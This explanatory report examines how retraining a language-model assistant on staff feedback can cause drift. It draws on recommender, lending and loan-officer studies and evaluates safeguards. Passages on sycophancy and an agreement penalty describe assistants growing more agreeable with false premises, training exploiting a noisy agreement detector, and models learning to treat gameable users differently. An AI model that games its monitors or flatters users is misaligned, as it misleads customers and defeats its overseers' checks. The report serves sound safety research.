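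Even if the recommender did model its users more accurately, that may not have been good for them. The study measured how long people used the app, but not how well they slept or whether they were glad they had stayed up. The campaign's designers wanted less late-night use, but the platform's recommender was built to increase engagement and could use responses to the campaign to do so.

The insurer could use the same mechanism deliberately. If the assistant has stopped suggesting second inspections, the log no longer shows whether handlers would accept them. Adding the suggestion to some suitable drafts for a week would produce new evidence. But if the training reward still favoured fast closure, the assistant might learn from that week's data which inspection requests slow handlers down, and become even less likely to suggest them.

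### Whether recommendations change people's opinions

A feed can change what people see, but the evidence on whether it changes their opinions is mixed. In an experiment described by Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Milli and colleagues also cite research finding that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which weakens the claim that recommendations alone lead people to extreme material.

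Smaller changes aimed at particular content have had measurable effects. During the 2024 US election campaign, a Stanford-led team used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans (ScienceBlog, *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*). Making hostile political posts more or less prominent shifted people's feelings about the other party by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer". An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considered this shift small but meaningful, roughly equal to three years of ordinary change.

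A longer experiment on X suggests that the order in which users see algorithmic and chronological feeds matters. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023, according to Nature Asia. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect.

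One reason may be that, as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes, people kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. Those accounts stayed in the chronological feed after the algorithm was gone. This gives some real-world support to the earlier concern that restoring an old version of the insurer's assistant might not restore the handlers' old habits. An experiment that only removed the assistant could also find no effect because the handlers' habits had already formed.

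Results on diversity also conflict. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a field experiment on a shopping site in which recommendations made individuals' purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse. They also cite work on Spotify that found a decline in the diversity of people's listening. These results don't support a general claim that recommenders either narrow or broaden people's choices.

### Testing exposure, compounding and preferences separately

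Claims about recommenders often combine three possible effects, each of which needs a different test. A ranking may change what people see, retraining may increase that change, and people may come to want different things.

| Claim | Comparison that can test it | Equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking affects exposure | What the same person would see with and without the ranking at one moment | Drafts from the old and new assistants for the same claims |
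| Retraining compounds the effect | Several rounds of a system that retrains on reactions to its own outputs, and of one that doesn't | Successive assistants trained on letters from handlers who see drafts, and on letters from handlers who don't |
| People's preferences change | Surveys of people randomly assigned to different feeds, including after the feeds return to normal | Handlers' decisions on sample claims, without drafts, before and after months of using the assistant |

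The evidence is strongest for recommender systems' effect on exposure, meaning what people see. The audits of Twitter and X compared two feeds for the same people, so differences between people can't explain the results. Neither audit followed a recommender through repeated retraining. Milli and colleagues note that the true long-term effect could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. For example, people may post more of what the algorithm promotes, which would also change the chronological feed.

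Most of the evidence for compounding comes from simulations. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that the effects of one week's data on a recommender can last for months. However, the effect on late-night use shrank over those months, so the experiment is evidence that effects persist but not that they compound.

The opinion experiments are evidence about preferences, and they show that lasting changes are possible but not inevitable. Clicks alone can't show whether preferences have changed. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' choices changed even though the researchers held their tastes constant, and anyone who saw only the clicks might have concluded that the tastes had changed.

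Few studies have tested remedies for bias over repeated rounds. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, searched for studies that tested a remedy either in a simulation with several rounds or on live users, and 24 of the 347 papers they screened qualified. They also cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested remedies on past data without updating the model. In some simulations they cite, remedies that worked at first later failed. A successful test after one round would therefore be weak evidence that the insurer had solved the problem.

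### The benefits and costs of random exposure

A recommender can gather evidence about neglected items by showing some of them at random. Suppose the kettle shop follows the second rule for 90% of visitors and chooses a kettle at random for the other 10%. If it trains on everyone's clicks together, kettle A's share of visitors still rises to about 95%. Kettle B no longer disappears, but the random group's clicks are too few to outweigh those of the other visitors.

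Clicks from the visitors who were shown kettles at random are more useful on their own. In this group, both kettles get the same exposure and, apart from luck, the same number of clicks. If the shop ranks the kettles using only these clicks, or gives them enough extra weight, the false lead disappears. Random exposure therefore helps most when the company records which choices were random and treats them differently in training.

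Ranking items entirely at random makes recommendations much less useful. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) tested ranking methods on past shopping sessions at the fashion retailer Zalando. Random ordering put 49.5% fewer of the items customers had responded to in the top six places. This probably overstates the loss, because customers had responded to items in the order the existing system chose. If a shop randomised 5% of its lists and each of those lost half its value, the average loss across all lists would be 2.5%.

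Zalando also tried a simpler method. Customers notice items near the top of a page more, so those items get extra clicks whatever their quality. During training, the team included each item's position as an input so that the model could attribute some of the clicks to position. When the model ranked items for customers, the team set this input to the same default value for every item.

In a live test over several weeks, the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, and a measure of how widely customers' activity spread across the catalogue rose by 3.1%. Engagement and financial results didn't change significantly. This method can correct for an item's low position on the page, but it can't provide evidence about items nobody saw.

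An insurer can't randomly refuse claims as an experiment, but it can safely randomise the order of two acceptable drafts, as Airbnb did with its support agents, or withhold the draft for a random selection of claims. Withholding drafts takes handlers some extra time, but it shows what they write when the assistant hasn't influenced that letter.

### What carries over to staff feedback

The basic problem applies directly to handlers, who, like shoppers, can react only to what they see. Lenders have a related problem, called selective labels, because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The difference between engagement and stated preference probably applies too, because the letter a handler accepts on a busy Friday may not be the one they would choose with more time.

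The insurer has far fewer people to learn from. Suppose its handlers accept 75% of drafts that request a second inspection and 80% of similar drafts that don't. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, the insurer would need about 1,100 drafts of each kind. If its 50 handlers send 1,500 letters a week and it randomises 5% of them, collecting enough drafts would take 29 weeks. An insurer that retrained the assistant every month would have replaced it several times by then.

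The handlers also share managers, so their opinions aren't fully independent. If the correlation between any two handlers' judgements were just 0.1, the average of all 50 judgements would be only about as reliable as the average from eight independent people. Collecting more letters from the same office wouldn't fix this. Users of a large platform also influence one another, but they don't all share a manager.

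Recommenders and language models produce different kinds of output, which could help or harm the insurer. A recommender chooses from a catalogue, so a shop can always bring back a neglected kettle. Once retraining has made a language model unlikely to request inspections, the insurer might rarely get a draft that requests one, even by asking for several alternatives. However, a handler can write the missing request into the letter, while a shopper can't add a product to the page. Accepting a letter is also weaker evidence about each of its parts than a click is about a kettle.

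Finally, handlers have a duty to do the job properly. Unlike someone scrolling through videos, a handler has to deal with dull claims as well as interesting ones and may have to justify a decision later. This gives handlers a reason to correct drafts that a casual user would ignore, so the findings about outrage and late-night viewing probably overstate some risks for an office. But a bad letter mainly harms the customer, whereas a platform's users mostly experience the results of their own clicks.

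## What credit systems show

A lender can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by risking money on a loan, whereas a shop can test demand for a neglected kettle by putting it back on the page. Credit also offers the closest historical parallel to staff feedback, because loan officers, many of whom work under sales targets, supply much of the data that lenders' models use.

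### Errors that produce no evidence

Because of selective labels, a lender may know the outcomes of only a small share of the applications it receives. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made to the loan platform LendingClub in 2012, of which only 53,367 (about 14%) became loans with a known outcome.

Suppose a lender earns £150 from each repaid loan and loses £850 on each default, so it refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 15%. The true default rate is 10% for both salaried and self-employed applicants, but four of the lender's first 20 self-employed borrowers default. The probability of four or more defaults in a group that size is about 13%. The lender's model now estimates the risk for self-employed people at 20%, so the lender stops lending to them.

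If 1,000 people from each group apply every year, after five years the lender has 5,000 more results for salaried borrowers and still only 20 for the self-employed. Retraining leaves the estimate for the self-employed at 20%. The lender loses an average profit of £50 on each self-employed applicant it turns away, or £50,000 a year. Its tests won't reveal this, because it can check only its predictions for salaried borrowers, which are correct.

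The opposite mistake, underestimating risk, produces the data needed to correct it. If the model predicted that 5% of self-employed people would default and the true rate was 25%, the lender would grant 1,000 loans and soon see about 250 defaults instead of the expected 50.

Something similar could happen at the insurer. If a handler orders an unnecessary second inspection, the insurer can see that it wasted the fee because the report contains nothing new. But if a handler skips a necessary one, there is no report to show the mistake. An assistant that suggests too few inspections is therefore much harder to correct than one that suggests too many.

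Retraining can also make such an error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay and one in ten has a certain feature. The model can treat the feature only as neutral or as a good sign. If it were trained on every applicant's results, it would treat the feature as neutral. But if the model starts with even a slight preference for the feature, the lender accepts only the people who have it. They all repay, and the next round of training makes the preference as strong as the model allows. This happens even though applicants don't react to the model. The example is designed to produce the largest possible error, so it shows that the usual guarantees can fail but doesn't measure how far a typical lender would go wrong.

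### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders can try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. The simplest versions take the estimates from a model trained on accepted applicants, which is the model that needs correcting. In the example above, the lender would label one in five rejected self-employed applicants as having defaulted. After a year its estimate would still be 20%, but it would appear to rest on 1,020 results instead of 20.

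The estimates are even less reliable if staff overrule the model for reasons missing from the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions lenders who manually reject applicants with a court judgment against them. An accepted and a rejected applicant can then look identical in the data but carry very different risks. The insurer's log has the same weakness because it omits the phone call to the plumber.

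Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference properly because Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of the applicants Monedo accepted in the usual way, 39% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of the random group.

The researchers compared nine ways of correcting the training data. Only four ranked better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants, and assuming that all of them would default gave the worst results. The best method added only a few rejected applicants, who were neither too similar to the accepted ones nor too different from them, and whose outcomes could be estimated fairly confidently. It also used one kind of model to estimate outcomes and another to make lending decisions, so that the lending model wasn't trained on its own mistakes. The method lowered the share of bad loans among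 those the model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%.

Missing outcomes did more damage to testing than to training. In a simulation, a test on accepted loans predicted that about 1% of new loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore also included rejected applicants in the test, using the lender's existing risk scores to roughly estimate their outcomes. They estimate that better training data would add $2.97 of profit to an average loan of $375, and that better testing would add $29.27 if the lender used it to decide what share of applicants to accept. Both figures are based on assumed interest rates and losses rather than Monedo's actual earnings. Still, they suggest that the insurer should add independently checked claims to its tests before adding them to its training data.

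Valdrighi and colleagues propose using a range instead of a single guess. The lender states the lowest and highest plausible chance that each rejected applicant would have repaid, and trains against the worst case within that range. For a common type of model, the resulting error in one round is at most a constant times

(share of applicants rejected) × (average width of the range).

If the lender rejects 80% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the rejection rate multiplied by the range's width is 0.8. Narrowing the width to 0.2 reduces the product to 0.16. In simulated lending, this method came close to the results of training with every outcome known. It works only if the true chance lies within the range, and a lender that has never lent to a group has little evidence for choosing that group's range.

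### Lending to a random few

The direct remedy is to accept some applicants whom the model would reject. Suppose the lender in the example grants loans to a random 5% of self-employed applicants, or 50 a year. With a true default rate of 10%, about five default. The lender then has nine defaults in 70 loans, its estimate falls to 13%, and it starts lending to the group again. There is about a 23% chance that bad luck keeps the estimate above 15% after the first year, so the lender might have to continue for longer.

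If the lender had been right that the group defaulted 20% of the time, the 50 loans would have lost about £2,500, a small price for the chance to discover a mistake that costs £50,000 a year.

A real lender may face much worse odds. Under Kozodoi and colleagues' assumptions about interest, a $375 loan with a 66% chance of default loses about $80 on average if the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. At that rate, the 1,967 random loans would have cost about $158,000. A lender that gained $2.97 per loan from what it learned would need to make about 53,000 more loans to recover that.

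The cost depends heavily on whom the lender includes. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) studied a South African lender that randomly gave loans to some applicants who had narrowly missed approval. The loans appear to have been profitable, and the borrowers had more work, less hunger and less poverty than similar people who didn't get a loan. Monedo's random group, by contrast, represented everyone who applied. Experimenting near the cut-off is cheaper, but it can't show whether the model is wrong about people far below it.

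The insurer can experiment at lower risk than a lender. It could order a second inspection for a random sample of the leak claims that handlers are about to refuse. Each inspection would require a fee and some time, and the customer would get a more careful decision.

### Loan officers who changed the inputs

Missing outcomes can mislead a lender even if its staff are honest and careful. Sales targets also give staff a reason to supply misleading data. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 consumer loan applications made to a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The 5,634 loan officers were employees, and the data they entered into the bank's rating model determined whether a customer got a loan.

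An officer typed in details such as income and debts, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the number, size and terms of the loans they made, but not on whether customers repaid. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

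In one case, an officer applied for a €4,000 loan for a customer with €23,000 of debts and got a rating of 12, which missed the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the recorded monthly income slightly, lowered the recorded debts to €10,000 and got an 11. The officer then tried €19,000 for the debts, which failed again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

The bank's official systems kept only the last version of each application. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier versions because a little-used risk management system had saved them, which most officers didn't know. Officers rescored applications most often when the first rating just missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 without lowering its sales targets, the extra attempts moved to the new cut-off.

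Some of these changes could have been honest corrections, so the researchers checked which loans defaulted. For loans whose rating only just passed, the table shows the share of borrowers who defaulted within 12 months.

| Final rating | One or two attempts | Three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (until December 2008) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11 (from January 2009) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap was not significant for loans with better ratings. Defaults were also more common when an officer made the changes quickly, or when the changes reduced a customer's debts and expenses, which are easier to leave out than income is to invent. The first rating predicted defaults, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. Together, these results are strong evidence of manipulation, though they can't show which individual changes were dishonest.

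The later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), concludes that the practice was widespread and lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor sales manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year.

Berg and colleagues didn't study the effect of retraining the bank's model on the altered applications. The model would probably learn that customers with modest debts default surprisingly often, and then give worse ratings to customers whose debts really were modest. Handlers at the insurer could cause similar damage without changing the assistant directly. If they shortened a plumber's note so that a refusal looked better supported, the next version would learn that such thin evidence is enough for a refusal.

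Officers can also undermine a model without changing any data. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a 2005 trial at a large US bank. About half of the small-business loan officers in one region moved from a fixed salary to a lower salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer reached a decision. The bank didn't assign officers randomly but by the personnel computer system their branch used. The two groups had produced similar results before the trial.

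Officers with the bonus made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The applications they approved looked as good on paper as before, but the default rate rose by 24%. The researchers conclude that the officers had stopped acting on warning signs that never appeared in the file, such as those a careful interview might reveal. The bank's default model could also no longer predict which of these officers' loans would go bad, though it still worked for the other group. It failed on loans larger than those in its historical data.

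The quarter of the score that rewarded fast decisions closely resembles the handlers' closure target. As a safeguard, the bank withheld the bonus from officers if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. Defaults rose anyway, perhaps because reviewers saw the same favourable paperwork.

### When staff judgement improves on a model

Other studies found that people made better lending decisions when they could depart from a model's advice. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) covered 428 companies that lend to business customers by letting them pay later for goods. The companies all used the same commercial model, which recommended how much credit to give each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider for adjusting the recommendation and told them to use their expertise and private information.

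Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among companies with the slider. The benefit came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. For public companies and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no clear difference. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, it made late payment worse. Companies with the slider also received more new orders, so they may have accepted some risky customers to win sales. Costello and colleagues couldn't observe the incentives of the people who made the decisions, and two months is too short to reveal many bad debts.

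A more recent paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), examines loans approved in 2024 by a Chinese lender to small businesses. An AI model recommended the terms, and loan officers made the final decision after a short online interview. On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the model's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. But the officers improved on the model in 52% of cases, and the results varied widely.

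Officers added more value when their comments included information that was hard to record on a form, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They added less when they had personal ties to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might have been trying to meet a weekly target. The insurer's handler who is four claims short on a Friday afternoon is in a similar position.

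In July 2024, the lender began explicitly counting defaults on officers' recent loans in their performance reviews. Afterwards, private information added more value, and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm. But being behind colleagues did as much harm as before, and complex applications and tiredness reduced officers' contribution more than they had previously. Complexity and tiredness also explained more of the overall variation than incentives did. So removing the closure target might not be enough if handlers still have too many claims to read.

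The study shows associations at one company. It covers only approved loans, so it can't count the good customers whom officers turned away, which is the selective labels problem again.

Tian Lu of Arizona State University found in an experiment that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI system's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In car lending, by contrast, *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised comparison in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The algorithm and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm's advantage was larger where the underwriters were more likely to have a conflict of interest.

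Together, these studies suggest that staff improve on a model when they have information the model lacks, have time to think, and bear some responsibility for the result. The European bank's officers were paid by volume and handed each loan to another department after making it, whereas the companies with the slider were lending their own money. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) also suggests that responsibility matters. After many Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority in 2002 and 2003, internal ratings at the bank studied became better at predicting how loans turned out.

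Letting staff disagree openly may also matter. The European bank's officers couldn't overrule the model, so they could get a different answer only by changing the data. But nobody tested whether an override button would have stopped them, and the US officers had considerable freedom and still made worse loans once the bank paid them for volume. For the insurer, this means an edit is more trustworthy if the handler has spoken to the plumber and has no target to meet, so the log would need to record both facts.

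None of these studies followed a model through repeated retraining on employees' decisions, so they show how incentives can spoil the data for one round, but not how the damage would build up over several.

### When a lending decision changes the borrower

A lender's prediction can help cause the default it predicts. If the model classifies an applicant as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak call this a classic self-fulfilling prophecy.

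Suppose a group of borrowers would default 6% of the time if the lender charged no extra interest for risk. The lender adds one point of interest for each percentage point of predicted risk, and each added point raises the default rate by 0.4 points. A model that predicts 6% therefore produces a default rate of 8.4%. Repeated retraining on the results raises the rate to 9.4%, then 9.7%, until it settles at 10%. The final model predicts this rate correctly, but four of every ten defaults result from the interest added for risk.

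Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the lender could avoid this by predicting the risk at each interest rate. It could then see that a lower rate would prevent some defaults, provided it had charged similar people different rates in the past. Both reviews explain the mechanism without data from a real lender, so the strength of the effect in this example is an assumption.

An insurance assistant could create a similar loop. If it predicted that a customer would dispute a decision and therefore drafted a colder letter with more demands for documents, the letter might make a dispute more likely.

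Lending also affects how creditworthy borrowers appear the next time they apply. Lydia Liu and colleagues introduced a simulation of these delayed effects in 2018, and Valdrighi and colleagues adapted it for their experiments. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a simple version in which everyone has a credit score from 1 to 10. The score rises by one if the borrower repays, falls by one if they default, and stays the same if the lender rejects the application.

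If p is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the score by an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A loan to someone with a 40% chance of repaying therefore lowers their score by an average of 0.2, so generous lending can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Someone with a 70% chance gains 0.4 on average. But if the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to make a profit, it will reject this person every time, so their score will never improve. The lender's later data will seem to confirm that it was right to reject people with low scores.

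This evidence comes entirely from simulation, and the rule for how scores change is an assumption. Karlan and Zinman's experiment shows that getting a loan can change a real borrower's circumstances, but not how a lending rule affects scores over several rounds of retraining. The equivalent for the insurer would be a customer who has a claim refused, can't afford to repair the kitchen, and makes a larger claim the following winter.

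### Most office work has no repayment date

A loan eventually produces an outcome label. The companies in the slider experiment could see late payments within a month, Monedo could identify bad loans after three months, and the European bank could count defaults after a year. These results arrive late and exclude rejected applicants, but they don't depend on what a loan officer or manager thinks of the decision.

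The insurer's record of appeals gives it something similar but much weaker, because customers decide whether to appeal. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims a month and ten of those customers appeal successfully. A later version of the assistant might lead to 150 wrong refusals a month but write such confident letters that only eight customers appeal. The appeals record would look better even though the insurer was wrongly refusing more claims.

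Much office work doesn't produce even this kind of evidence. If an assistant summarises a meeting and leaves out an objection that the manager disliked, no later default or appeal will reveal the omission. The only label is the reader's approval. Berg and colleagues needed the default figures to distinguish manipulation from honest correction. If the bank had only the officers' final entries, it would have seen thousands of applications that met its standards.

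## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Nobody appears to have tested a safeguard in an organisation that retrains a language model on staff feedback over many rounds. The support for these safeguards comes from theory, experiments without employees or other fields, and some safeguards are only proposals. The table lists them in the order they would apply in a retraining round.

| Safeguard | What it should block | Evidence so far |
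|---|---|---|
| Blind review by outsiders | Agreement with managers, local targets | Proposal with some support from theory |
| Hiding rank and opinions | Agreement with managers | Proposal, based on tests of already trained models |
| Recording why staff accepted a draft | Local targets | Tried at Airbnb to improve data, not to limit drift |
| Capping each team's weight | One team's targets | Proposal |
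| Outcome labels | All three routes, in part | Carried over from lending |
| Fixed reference model | Gradual build-up from any cause | Theory and single-round experiments |
| Restarting | Build-up in the weights | Multi-round experiments without staff |
| Older and independent data | The model's influence on its own data | Theory and image experiments |
| Agreement penalty | Agreement with false premises | Theory, plus a test of a similar penalty |
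| Behaviour review before release | Any drift that reviewers notice | One company's commitment after a failure |
| Comparison with the original model | Slow drift from any cause | Standard statistics |
| Monitoring inside the model | Drift that tests miss | Proposal |

### Collecting better feedback

For blind review, the insurer would send a random sample of claims each week to reviewers outside the handlers' reporting line. A reviewer would see the claim file and two possible letters in random order, but not who handled the claim, what the team leader thinks of it or which letter the assistant drafted. The reviewer's choice would replace the handler's in the training data.

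The yes-man model suggests that this might work, because reviewers with no hint of the team leader's opinion can't adjust their answers to match it. Another reason is Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture that feedback favours agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response.

Reviewing 5% of the insurer's 1,500 weekly letters would take about 19 hours at 15 minutes each. The reviewers also wouldn't know about the phone call to the plumber unless the handler had recorded it, so they would sometimes mark a good edit as a mistake. Hiding one cue can also make people rely more on another, as when the managers who couldn't see their employees' self-ratings relied on the previous year's scores. Blind review doesn't correct for a belief that handlers and reviewers share, such as that most leak claims are exaggerated.

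The insurer could also remove names and job titles from the file before the assistant reads it. This might reduce deference to rank, since some models changed their answers more for a senior partner than for a colleague. But many of those models changed their answers for colleagues too, so it may help to remove opinions as well. The insurer would leave in a fact such as "the plumber says the pipe had dripped for months" but take out an opinion such as "I think this one is exaggerated". Sorting facts from opinions takes judgement, and rank is sometimes useful information, since a structural engineer's view of a cracked wall deserves more weight than a trainee's.

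Removing handlers' names would make it harder, but not impossible, for the assistant to learn which of them accept invented inspections. In the simulations with gameable users, the model could partly distinguish users by their replies alone.

Recording why a handler accepted a draft helps separate careful acceptances from hurried ones. The software could offer a few choices, such as "checked against the file", "spoke to someone" and "no time to check". At ten seconds a letter, this would take the office about four hours a week in total. Airbnb's experience suggests asking when the handler accepts the draft, because its agents' notes on missing information were less reliable when they wrote them afterwards. The answers would quickly become worthless if managers could see them, because few handlers would admit to sending a letter unchecked. Staff may manipulate a form that affects their bonus,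 as the loan officers did when they adjusted customers' debts until the software approved the loan.

One side effect of targets is that the fastest team writes the most training data. Capping a team's weight limits this effect. Suppose 25 handlers close 40 claims a week each and another 25 close 20, so the fast team supplies two thirds of the letters. Suppose also that ambiguous leak claims are equally common in both teams, and that the fast team refuses 40% of them and the other team 20%. An assistant that copies the mix will then refuse about 33%. Giving the teams equal weight lowers the figure to 30%, but it also reduces statistical precision somewhat, as if the insurer had about 1,330 letters instead of 1,500.

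The gain is small and disappears if every team has the same target. A cap also wouldn't stop the assistant from learning to treat a few handlers differently. In simulation, 2% of users were enough for this to happen.

Adding outcome labels is the most promising change to the data because they don't depend on staff opinions of a letter. The insurer could give more weight to letters that survived an appeal and less to letters that led to a reopened complaint. Evidence from lending suggests that it would also need outcomes for cases chosen at random, for example by ordering second inspections on a sample of planned refusals, because otherwise it would learn only about customers who complain.

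However, the labels arrive late. If appeals take three months, the insurer must either train on letters whose outcome it doesn't know or use data that is always three months old, which is awkward whenever the policy changes. One compromise is to train on recent letters and keep those with known outcomes for testing, because the lending research suggests that missing outcomes do more damage in testing than in training.

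### Limiting what training can change

A fixed reference model should slow drift whatever the cause, because it penalises total movement away from the original assistant. The evidence from Bhatia and colleagues' experiments covers only one round, and the argument that the safeguard works over many rounds rests on the algebra given earlier.

The penalty also slows changes the insurer wants. If head office tells handlers to offer temporary accommodation after every house fire, an assistant penalised for departing from last year's model will learn the rule more slowly. The insurer could make last month's assistant the new reference, but that would keep any drift that had already built up. A safer option would be to train the original model on a small set of letters that the policy team wrote to illustrate the new rule, and use the result as the reference.

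Restarting each round from the original model mostly prevented preference training from amplifying a trait, but the data could still carry traits from one model to the next. Restarting therefore works best alongside letters that the assistant didn't influence, which could come from the archive or from a random sample of claims where the software withholds the draft. Airbnb similarly recommends mixing old examples with new ones.

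Such data also has drawbacks. Old letters may follow rules that the insurer has since withdrawn, so somebody has to check them. Meta's social chatbot also performed better when it trained on conversations with its newest version. If handlers wrote the independent letters under the same closure target, training on those letters will push the assistant towards the same hasty refusals.

The seemingly simpler safeguard of removing bad examples led the assistant to talk users out of booking in the booking simulations. In recommender research, Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies with tests over several rounds or on live users. Of these, 54% measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, and only about a quarter measured both performance and fairness. Live tests were especially likely to measure performance alone, so some remedies may have passed without anyone checking whether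 they kept bias down.

### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for one kind of drift, a growing tendency to agree with false premises. Before optimising the language model, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false premise in the prompt:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ·A(x, y).

Here A is 1 if the response y endorses the false premise in x and 0 otherwise. Responses to prompts without a false premise keep their full reward. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

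λ = max{0, (1/k)·log(m_agree / m_correct)},

where k is again the optimisation pressure. The quantity m_agree is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m_correct is the same average over its correcting responses.

If agreeing drafts always earn 0.5 more than correcting ones and k is 1, the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage. The share of agreeing drafts then stays at 30% instead of rising to 41%.

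Comparing average rewards can give the wrong penalty. In the earlier example where one agreeing draft in ten was crude flattery, agreeing drafts had a slightly lower average reward than correcting ones, which suggests that no penalty is needed. But the formula gives a penalty of 0.30, because training would promote the subtler agreeing drafts.

The paper proves that training with this penalty gives the model closest to the one the uncorrected reward would have produced, among all models that agree with a given false premise no more often than the starting model did. The insurer's model would therefore keep most of what it learned from the feedback about tone, structure and policy terms.

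The paper's experiments support its account of the problem but don't test the penalty it proposes. In addition to the results described earlier, one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The researchers describe their analysis of the penalty as theoretical. The closest test, which they cite, is by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. This reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to pick the best of several responses. Nobody has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one, and neither study repeated the cycle of feedback and training.

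To use the penalty, the insurer would have to know which notes are wrong. It could take old claims with a known answer and plant a mistake in the handler's note. Calculating λ separately for every claim would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new claims. The paper also derives a single λ for all false premises, which keeps average agreement with them from rising, though agreement could still rise on leaks and fall on burglaries.

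The bigger weakness is the detector that decides whether a draft agrees. It could be another language model, a small classifier or a probe, which is a simple test applied to the model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that any such detector will be noisy, partly because a response can endorse a view by omission, and that training may exploit the detector's errors.

Suppose the detector misses one agreeing draft in five, because those drafts only hint at agreement. With the numbers above, one round raises total agreement from 30% to 33%, which looks like success. Under continual training with the same detector, total agreement reaches 93% after ten rounds, and nearly all of it is the kind the detector misses. To catch these drafts, people would have to keep reading what the detector had passed.

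The penalty also does not change the closure target, so an assistant could stop echoing handlers' mistakes and still refuse too many claims. The same mathematics would work for another feature, such as omitting a necessary second inspection, but only if the insurer could say which inspections were necessary.

### Deciding whether to release a version

Until the GPT-4o update in April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch focused on direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track general progress.

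In May 2025, OpenAI committed to formally approving a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could stop a release even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes offer early versions to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

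This is a sensible response to the failure, but a commitment isn't evidence that the new process works. Its value depends on whether people will use the veto when the usage figures are good. At the insurer, a claims director whose results depend on closing claims quickly would be a poor choice to hold the veto. A senior handler from another department could compare sample letters with the written policy, though vetoes based on impressions will sometimes delay a good version.

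Human judgement works better alongside a fixed test. Suppose the insurer builds a set of claims with false premises in the notes and counts how often each version goes along with them. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

claims per version. The number 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives about 680, and a slightly more exact version gives just under 690. A rise from 10% to 11% would take almost 15,000.

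Small changes can therefore pass one check after another. In the table, false agreement starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point each round. The insurer tests each version on 690 claims.

| Round | True rate | Chance of detecting a rise since the last version | Chance of detecting a rise since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 22% |
| 3 | 13% | 8% | 42% |
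| 5 | 15% | 8% | 80% |
| 10 | 20% | 7% | over 99% |
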